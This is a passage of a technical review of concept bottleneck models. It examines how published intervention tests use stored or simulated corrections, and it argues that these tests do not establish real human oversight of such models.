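A standard intervention changes one answer and is not reused. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory that stores the network's internal description of each picture it got wrong, together with the correction. For each new picture, the program finds the most similar stored mistake. If the distance between the two descriptions is below a threshold, it applies the old correction automatically. It can also flag pictures that resemble earlier mistakes for a person to check.

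Steinmann and colleagues tested the reuse of corrections on CUB by storing simulated corrections for the test photographs and applying them to copies altered with changed colours, blur, noise or blacked-out areas. On the pictures where the program reused a correction, species accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. Over the whole altered test set, it rose from 64.8% to 69.1%, while further training on the same corrected examples raised it to 74.7%.

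The copies showed the same birds as the originals, so a correct value for an original was also correct for its copy unless the alteration had hidden the relevant part of the bird. The result therefore doesn't show how well a correction transfers from one bird to another. A correction to a male blackbird's plumage, for example, could be wrong for a female even if the network represents the two pictures similarly.

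The memory also helped choose which pictures to show a person. When the program corrected the CUB pictures it had flagged, it achieved 75.5% of the largest possible improvement, compared with 70.1% when it chose pictures by the model's confidence in its answer and 34.3% when it chose at random.

Steinmann and colleagues assume that people's corrections are right, and warn that a malicious user could store wrong ones. Honest mistakes would do similar damage. If 10% of stored corrections are wrong and the program reuses each one 20 times, about 10% of the reused values are still wrong on average, but each mistake affects 20 more pictures. The program uses only the nearest correction, so a bad one isn't checked against others. Steinmann and colleagues suggest that combining several similar corrections could make reuse more robust, though people who misjudge the same shade would still outvote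 someone who got it right.

A person can inspect the memory and delete a bad entry, but removing a wrong correction is much harder once further training has absorbed it into the network's weights. Penaloza and colleagues tried such training by giving a CBM new concept labels in batches to simulate human corrections. With a uniform starting assumption about the concepts, the model did worse with all the new labels than with half of them, probably because its concept scores drifted away from what the second stage had learned to use. Keeping each update close to the previous version of the model solved this problem, but would not by itself identify a wrong correction.

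### Whose answers the tests used

None of these tests had a trained specialist correct a running model.

| Method | Source of the answers or corrections |
|---|---|
| Learning to defer | Simulated people; recorded class labels from people on CIFAR-10H |
| Ranking by uncertainty | Class-level labels on CUB; experts' stored labels on SkinCon |
| Sharpness-aware training | Class-level labels |
| Soft-label training | Simulated probabilities; crowd workers' probabilities in CUB-S |
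| Preference loss | Stored dataset labels |
| Memory of corrections | Stored dataset labels |

The SkinCon test comes closest, because specialists supplied the values. But they labelled the photographs for a dataset, without seeing the models' scores, so the test can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong score or left a correct one unchanged.

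## What published intervention tests are said to show about human oversight

Few experiments have had people intervene on a running model, but papers on new concept-based models often describe their tests as human intervention. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls this a key advantage, because a user can overwrite predicted concepts with their true values and improve the decision. It then simulates the user by copying stored labels into the model, one group of concepts at a time, in random order. Accuracy rises with every group, and the paper concludes that its models actually use accurate concept information. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't test whether a user would know the true values.

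Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use small decision trees to rank the concepts most worth checking. They have in mind emergency rooms, where a practitioner has time to check only a few. For bird photographs, a program that supplies stored labels stands in for the practitioner. The news articles and restaurant reviews had no human concept labels, so three doctoral students in statistics or computer science labelled a small set of them. The model had misclassified every text in that set, so the test could measure how often human corrections fixed wrong answers, but not how often they spoiled right ones.

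Other papers make narrower claims. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports over 90% accuracy on a version of CUB with an incomplete concept list, after a program has corrected every listed concept, and concludes that its models respond to corrections. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general measure of how much corrections help and extends corrections to networks without a bottleneck.

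The table compares these four papers with three more from 2026: *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues), *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues) and *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues). The entries for CUB assume the usual class-level labels.

| Paper | Source of corrections | What the values describe | Assumed error rate | Who picks the concepts | Does a person correct the model? | Wording |
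|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna and colleagues | Stored labels | Class on CUB, image on chest x-rays | None | Program | No | A human user "may interact with" the model |
| Shen and colleagues | Stored labels for birds, three students for texts | Class for birds, single text otherwise | None | Program | No, the students only label | "realistic human-in-the-loop settings" |
| *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* | Stored labels | Whatever the dataset stores | None | Program, at random | No | "a user can overwrite predicted concepts" |
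| *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* | Stored labels | Class on CUB | None | Program | No | "responsive to concept corrections" |
| Shi and colleagues | Object detector | Image, but only concepts listed for its true class | None, though an audit found errors | Program, all concepts labelled present | No | "Human Intervention" |
| Cagliyan and colleagues | Phrase found in training captions | Class | None | Program, highest-ranked phrase | No | "Faithfulness via Human Intervention" |
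| Skirzyński and colleagues | True values, simulated expert or language model | Image | 0%, 20% or about 20% | Program, by likely effect on the answer | No | "decision support" |

Seven papers are too few to show how common each practice is, and the studies by Collins and colleagues and by Pugnana and colleagues did allow for fallible people. But a paper's wording clearly isn't a reliable guide to its protocol. Of the seven, the two papers that use "human intervention" as a heading have the corrections that depend most directly on knowing the right answer.

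The choice of dataset adds to the problem. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB, which they list among the datasets with no well-defined use case. This means that correcting CUB's concepts has no clear practical consequences.

### Adding a phrase from the right class

Cagliyan and colleagues built a system whose bottleneck is ordinary text. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, writes several captions for each photograph. A program replaces any class names with neutral words such as "the object". A text classifier then predicts the class from the captions alone.

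The concepts come from the trained classifier. A program takes the training pictures that the classifier classified correctly, deletes phrases from their captions, and measures how much the score for the correct class drops. The program then groups similar phrases and ranks them for each class by the total drop.

For the intervention test, Cagliyan and colleagues took the 20 classes with the most mistakes in each of three datasets. They added the top-ranked phrase of the picture's true class to each caption and ran the classifier again.

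| Pictures from the 20 most confused classes | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| CUB | 41.7% | 55.5% |

The gains of 12 to 14 points show that the phrases offered as explanations influence the classifier's predictions on captions it wasn't trained on. But the gains are partly a result of the test's design. The program chose phrases whose deletion lowered the score of their class, so adding them back should usually raise that score.

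A more basic problem with the test as a model of human correction is that the program needs the true class to choose the phrase and never checks whether the picture shows what the phrase describes. If the top phrase for the American Goldfinch were "bright yellow body", the program would add it to the caption of a dull brown winter bird, and the test would count the new answer as a success even though the caption was now false.

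Cagliyan and colleagues do not report a test that adds the top phrase of a wrong class. This simple control would show how much harm a careless correction could do.

Captions may also make mistakes harder to notice. A conventional CBM has a score for "yellow body" even when the model gets it wrong, so a person can check it in the list. If a caption omits the colour, the person would have to notice the omission and describe the colour in her own words, and her wording might affect the classifier less than the phrase the program selected.

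### Raising the concepts that a detector found

Shi and colleagues use a different design, based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Their system scores both the picture and the name of each possible class on the same list of named concepts. It then picks the class whose scores best match the picture's, using only the five concepts that contribute most.

Their main test adds a fixed amount to the score of every concept labelled present in the picture. They tried three amounts on CUB and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also tried the standard intervention, which replaces the scores with the labels.

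| Change to the picture's concept scores | ImageNet, right | CUB, right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Replace all scores with yes-or-no labels | 49.4% | 58.6% |
| Raise concepts labelled present, smallest amount | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Raise them four times as much | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| Smallest amount, but with labels shuffled across concepts | 81.1% | 53.5% |

The smallest increase corrected 41% of the wrong answers on ImageNet and made 2.7% of the right ones wrong. On CUB, it corrected 61% of the wrong answers and made 9.9% of the right ones wrong.

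Replacing the scores with the labels did great damage. Shi and colleagues point out that this discards the graded scores and treats every concept the labels missed as absent. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the gain depends on applying corrections in a particular way and doesn't occur when someone simply enters the right values.

The shuffled labels are a permutation control: they keep the number of raised concepts per picture and the overall frequency of each concept, but break the link between a label and the concept it names. The gain disappears with shuffled labels, so raising arbitrary concepts isn't enough. Shi and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the match between concept names and model scores.

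How the labels were made allows another explanation. A language model first lists typical features, surroundings and broader categories for each class. An object detector, OWLv2, then searches each training picture only for the concepts listed for its class, and all other concepts count as absent. Shi and colleagues don't describe a separate procedure for test pictures. If they used the same one, every concept they raised came from the correct class's list, so the corrections carried information about the correct class as well as the picture. Shuffling removes both kinds of information at once.

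Another of their experiments suggests how much the list alone could raise accuracy. They deleted every concept outside the true class's list, without using the detector's findings about the picture. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.9% to 86.5%, almost as much as in the intervention test. But when they trained a version that ignored unsearched concepts instead of treating them as absent, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 80.9%. A more informative control would search every picture for all 4,751 concepts, or shuffle the labels only within the true class's list.

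The detector also made mistakes. People audited 453 picture-concept pairs and judged 90.7% of the sampled "present" labels correct. They also found that 72.9% of the sampled high-scoring concepts outside the class's list were visible, although the labels treated them as absent.

Shi and colleagues give two examples they call expert-guided. In one, the model wrongly answers "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", though the picture has no such sign. They fix the answer by setting that concept to zero in the description of the class. In the other, they give "barbershop" and "barber chair" equal values for "a customer", which corrects five answers and makes two others wrong in a set of 100 pictures. These edits change how the model describes a class, so they could affect many pictures, whereas an ordinary correction affects one.

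In a separate study, people compared explanations for 100 ImageNet pictures and tended to prefer the new model's. But they saw the correct class next to each picture, so the study measured which explanation they liked, not whether they could find a mistake.

### One model, three correctors

Skirzyński and colleagues varied the corrector directly, using data they generated. They distinguish two types of intervention. In confirmation, a person checks a predicted concept and changes its value, as in the other tests here. In manipulation, a person edits the input, for example by enhancing faint dots in a picture of a skin lesion until the model detects them. Manipulation changes what the first stage of the model receives, so success at one type doesn't guarantee success at the other.

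Their main task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, which differ in body parts such as feet and knees. Anyone can check the parts by looking, but the rule linking them to the type is hard to guess. This makes the task a better model of decision support than CUB, where a birder may simply recognise the species.

Three correctors supplied the values: a program with the true values, a simulated expert that was right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model that was given the picture. The table shows the results for a standard CBM trained on the seven concepts that determine the type. The CBM got 84.5% right without corrections, and an ordinary network got about 88%.

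| Corrector | Up to one concept | Up to three concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The CBM beats the ordinary network by about four points when given true concept values, but falls about two points behind when the simulated expert corrects every concept. The expert helps most when correcting only one concept, because further corrections replace more values that the model already had right.

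The language model was also correct about 80% of the time, but it did no better than chance at judging whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two correctors' answers on knees alone, the benefits of their corrections swapped too. So the benefit of correction didn't depend only on the average error rate.

Correcting concepts to their true values couldn't make up for concepts missing from the list. In another version, the concepts covered only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. With every listed concept corrected, the CBM got 77% of those robots right, compared with 92% of the rest.

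These are tests of mechanisms, and Skirzyński and colleagues say the benchmarks are for diagnosing models, not ranking them. The expert's 80% is an assumption. Errors spread evenly across concepts are probably easier to study than uneven ones, but less realistic.

### Concept labels made by other models

Many recent CBMs get all their concept labels from a vision-language model instead of from people, which is much cheaper. If an intervention test then uses those labels as the "true" values, it measures how the CBM responds to corrections from another model rather than from a person.

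In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared three such designs with reference labels on three datasets. They gave every design the reference list of concepts to isolate the quality of the labels. They measured how well the scores ranked pictures with a concept above pictures without it, rather than plain accuracy. The models' labels could differ considerably from the experts', depending on the task, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. Many of the resulting CBMs still gave right answers based on poor concepts, so task accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

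Agreement can depend on the kind of concept. The object detector that Shi and colleagues used was fairly reliable in their audit but failed on phrases about actions and relations. They made 236 pairs of phrases, such as "a dog jumping for a frisbee" and "a dog resting beside a frisbee", with only one phrase in each pair true of the picture. The detector preferred the true phrase in 53.8% of pairs, barely better than guessing, and accepted 97.0% of the false phrases. GPT-4o preferred the true phrase in 82.6% of pairs, though it had helped write the phrases.

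A person's accurate corrections may not fit what a model learned from such labels. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a CBM on robot concepts that CLIP had labelled. Replacing all the model's concept scores with the true values reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, they also tried rounding the model's own scores to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although rounding changed none of the model's answers about the concepts, so most of the loss came from removing information leaked through the scores. Any test of corrections could include this simple control.

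Combining expert labels with a vision-language model may work better. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) describe a method that spreads expert labels from a small part of the data to pictures that a vision-language model represents similarly. With expert labels for as little as 1% of the data, the method predicted concepts more accurately than designs that relied on the vision-language model alone. However, it takes the expert labels as correct, so an expert's mistake could spread to similar pictures.

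### From a responsive model to human oversight

These experiments show that a model's answer improves when its concept values are right. The claim that people can therefore oversee the model by correcting its concepts is an inference. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which sets the oversight duty for high-risk AI systems, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system produces. Copying true values into a CBM tests whether one form of override would work, but not whether anyone would know when to use it.

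The inference needs at least five further premises:

1. The person and the model mean the same thing by the name of a concept.
2. The mistake appears in a concept on the list.
3. The person notices the mistake without already knowing the right answer.
4. Her changes fix more answers than they spoil.
5. She has the time and authority to make them before the decision takes effect.

The permutation control is relevant to the first premise, and the robots with unfamiliar feet show how the second can fail. None of the seven papers in the table tests whether people notice mistakes. The simulated expert is only a partial test of the fourth premise, because a program chose which concepts to correct. In the 2025 study, lay people's corrections made an accurate model worse, so people can fail by overriding good output as well as by accepting bad output. This suggests that the third and fourth premises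 can't be assumed.

These tests rarely account for time, but Skirzyński and colleagues do so in a second task, in which a model checks Sudoku boards and defers the uncertain ones. Verifying up to three of the 27 concepts on each deferred board raised the CBM's net saving of work from 79.8% to 81.9%. Verifying all 27 lowered it to 74.5%, because the extra checks took more work than they saved. These estimates vary widely between runs, so the direction of each change is more informative than the exact figures.

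The measure that Laguna and colleagues propose makes the missing step easier to see. They define a model's "intervenability" as the average reduction in loss after a correction:

E[ L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y) ]

Here L penalises wrong answers, y is the right answer, and ŷ and ŷ′ are the model's answers before and after the correction. The average covers both the pictures and the corrected values. Laguna and colleagues note that these values can be the truth or a person's beliefs, and that real people's interventions could replace simulated ones. The formula therefore applies equally well to a fallible person:

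benefit from the person = benefit from true values − loss caused by her errors

Most published tests measure only the gain from error-free corrections. In the robot task, correcting every concept without error raised accuracy by 7.5 points. The simulated expert's errors reduced that gain by 6.0 points, to 1.5. The language model's errors reduced it by 8.4 points, so its corrections lowered accuracy slightly.

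Researchers who use perfect corrections have good reason to measure that first term. If correct values don't change a model's output, even a skilled person can't oversee the model by supplying them. Researchers can find this out in minutes with stored labels, before asking a radiologist to spend days on it, and others can repeat the test exactly. The test also gives an upper bound on what people could achieve, which helps researchers rule out designs and compare models under the same conditions.

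Laguna and colleagues give another reason for working with concepts. A doctor can always reject a model's final answer, but she may not know how several findings combine to determine it. If she can judge each finding, a model that combines them correctly could use her judgments to reach a better decision than she would alone.

The upper bound holds only under certain conditions, though. Class-level labels can give away the species, so a test on CUB may show larger gains than any accurate observer could produce. True values can even lead to lower accuracy than mistaken ones. In one robot experiment, a language model wrote the concept list, and a CBM variant that trains its concept and answer predictions jointly got 84.5% right without corrections. Correcting every concept with its true value reduced this to 70.5%, while less accurate corrections from a different language model reduced it only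 to 74.0%.
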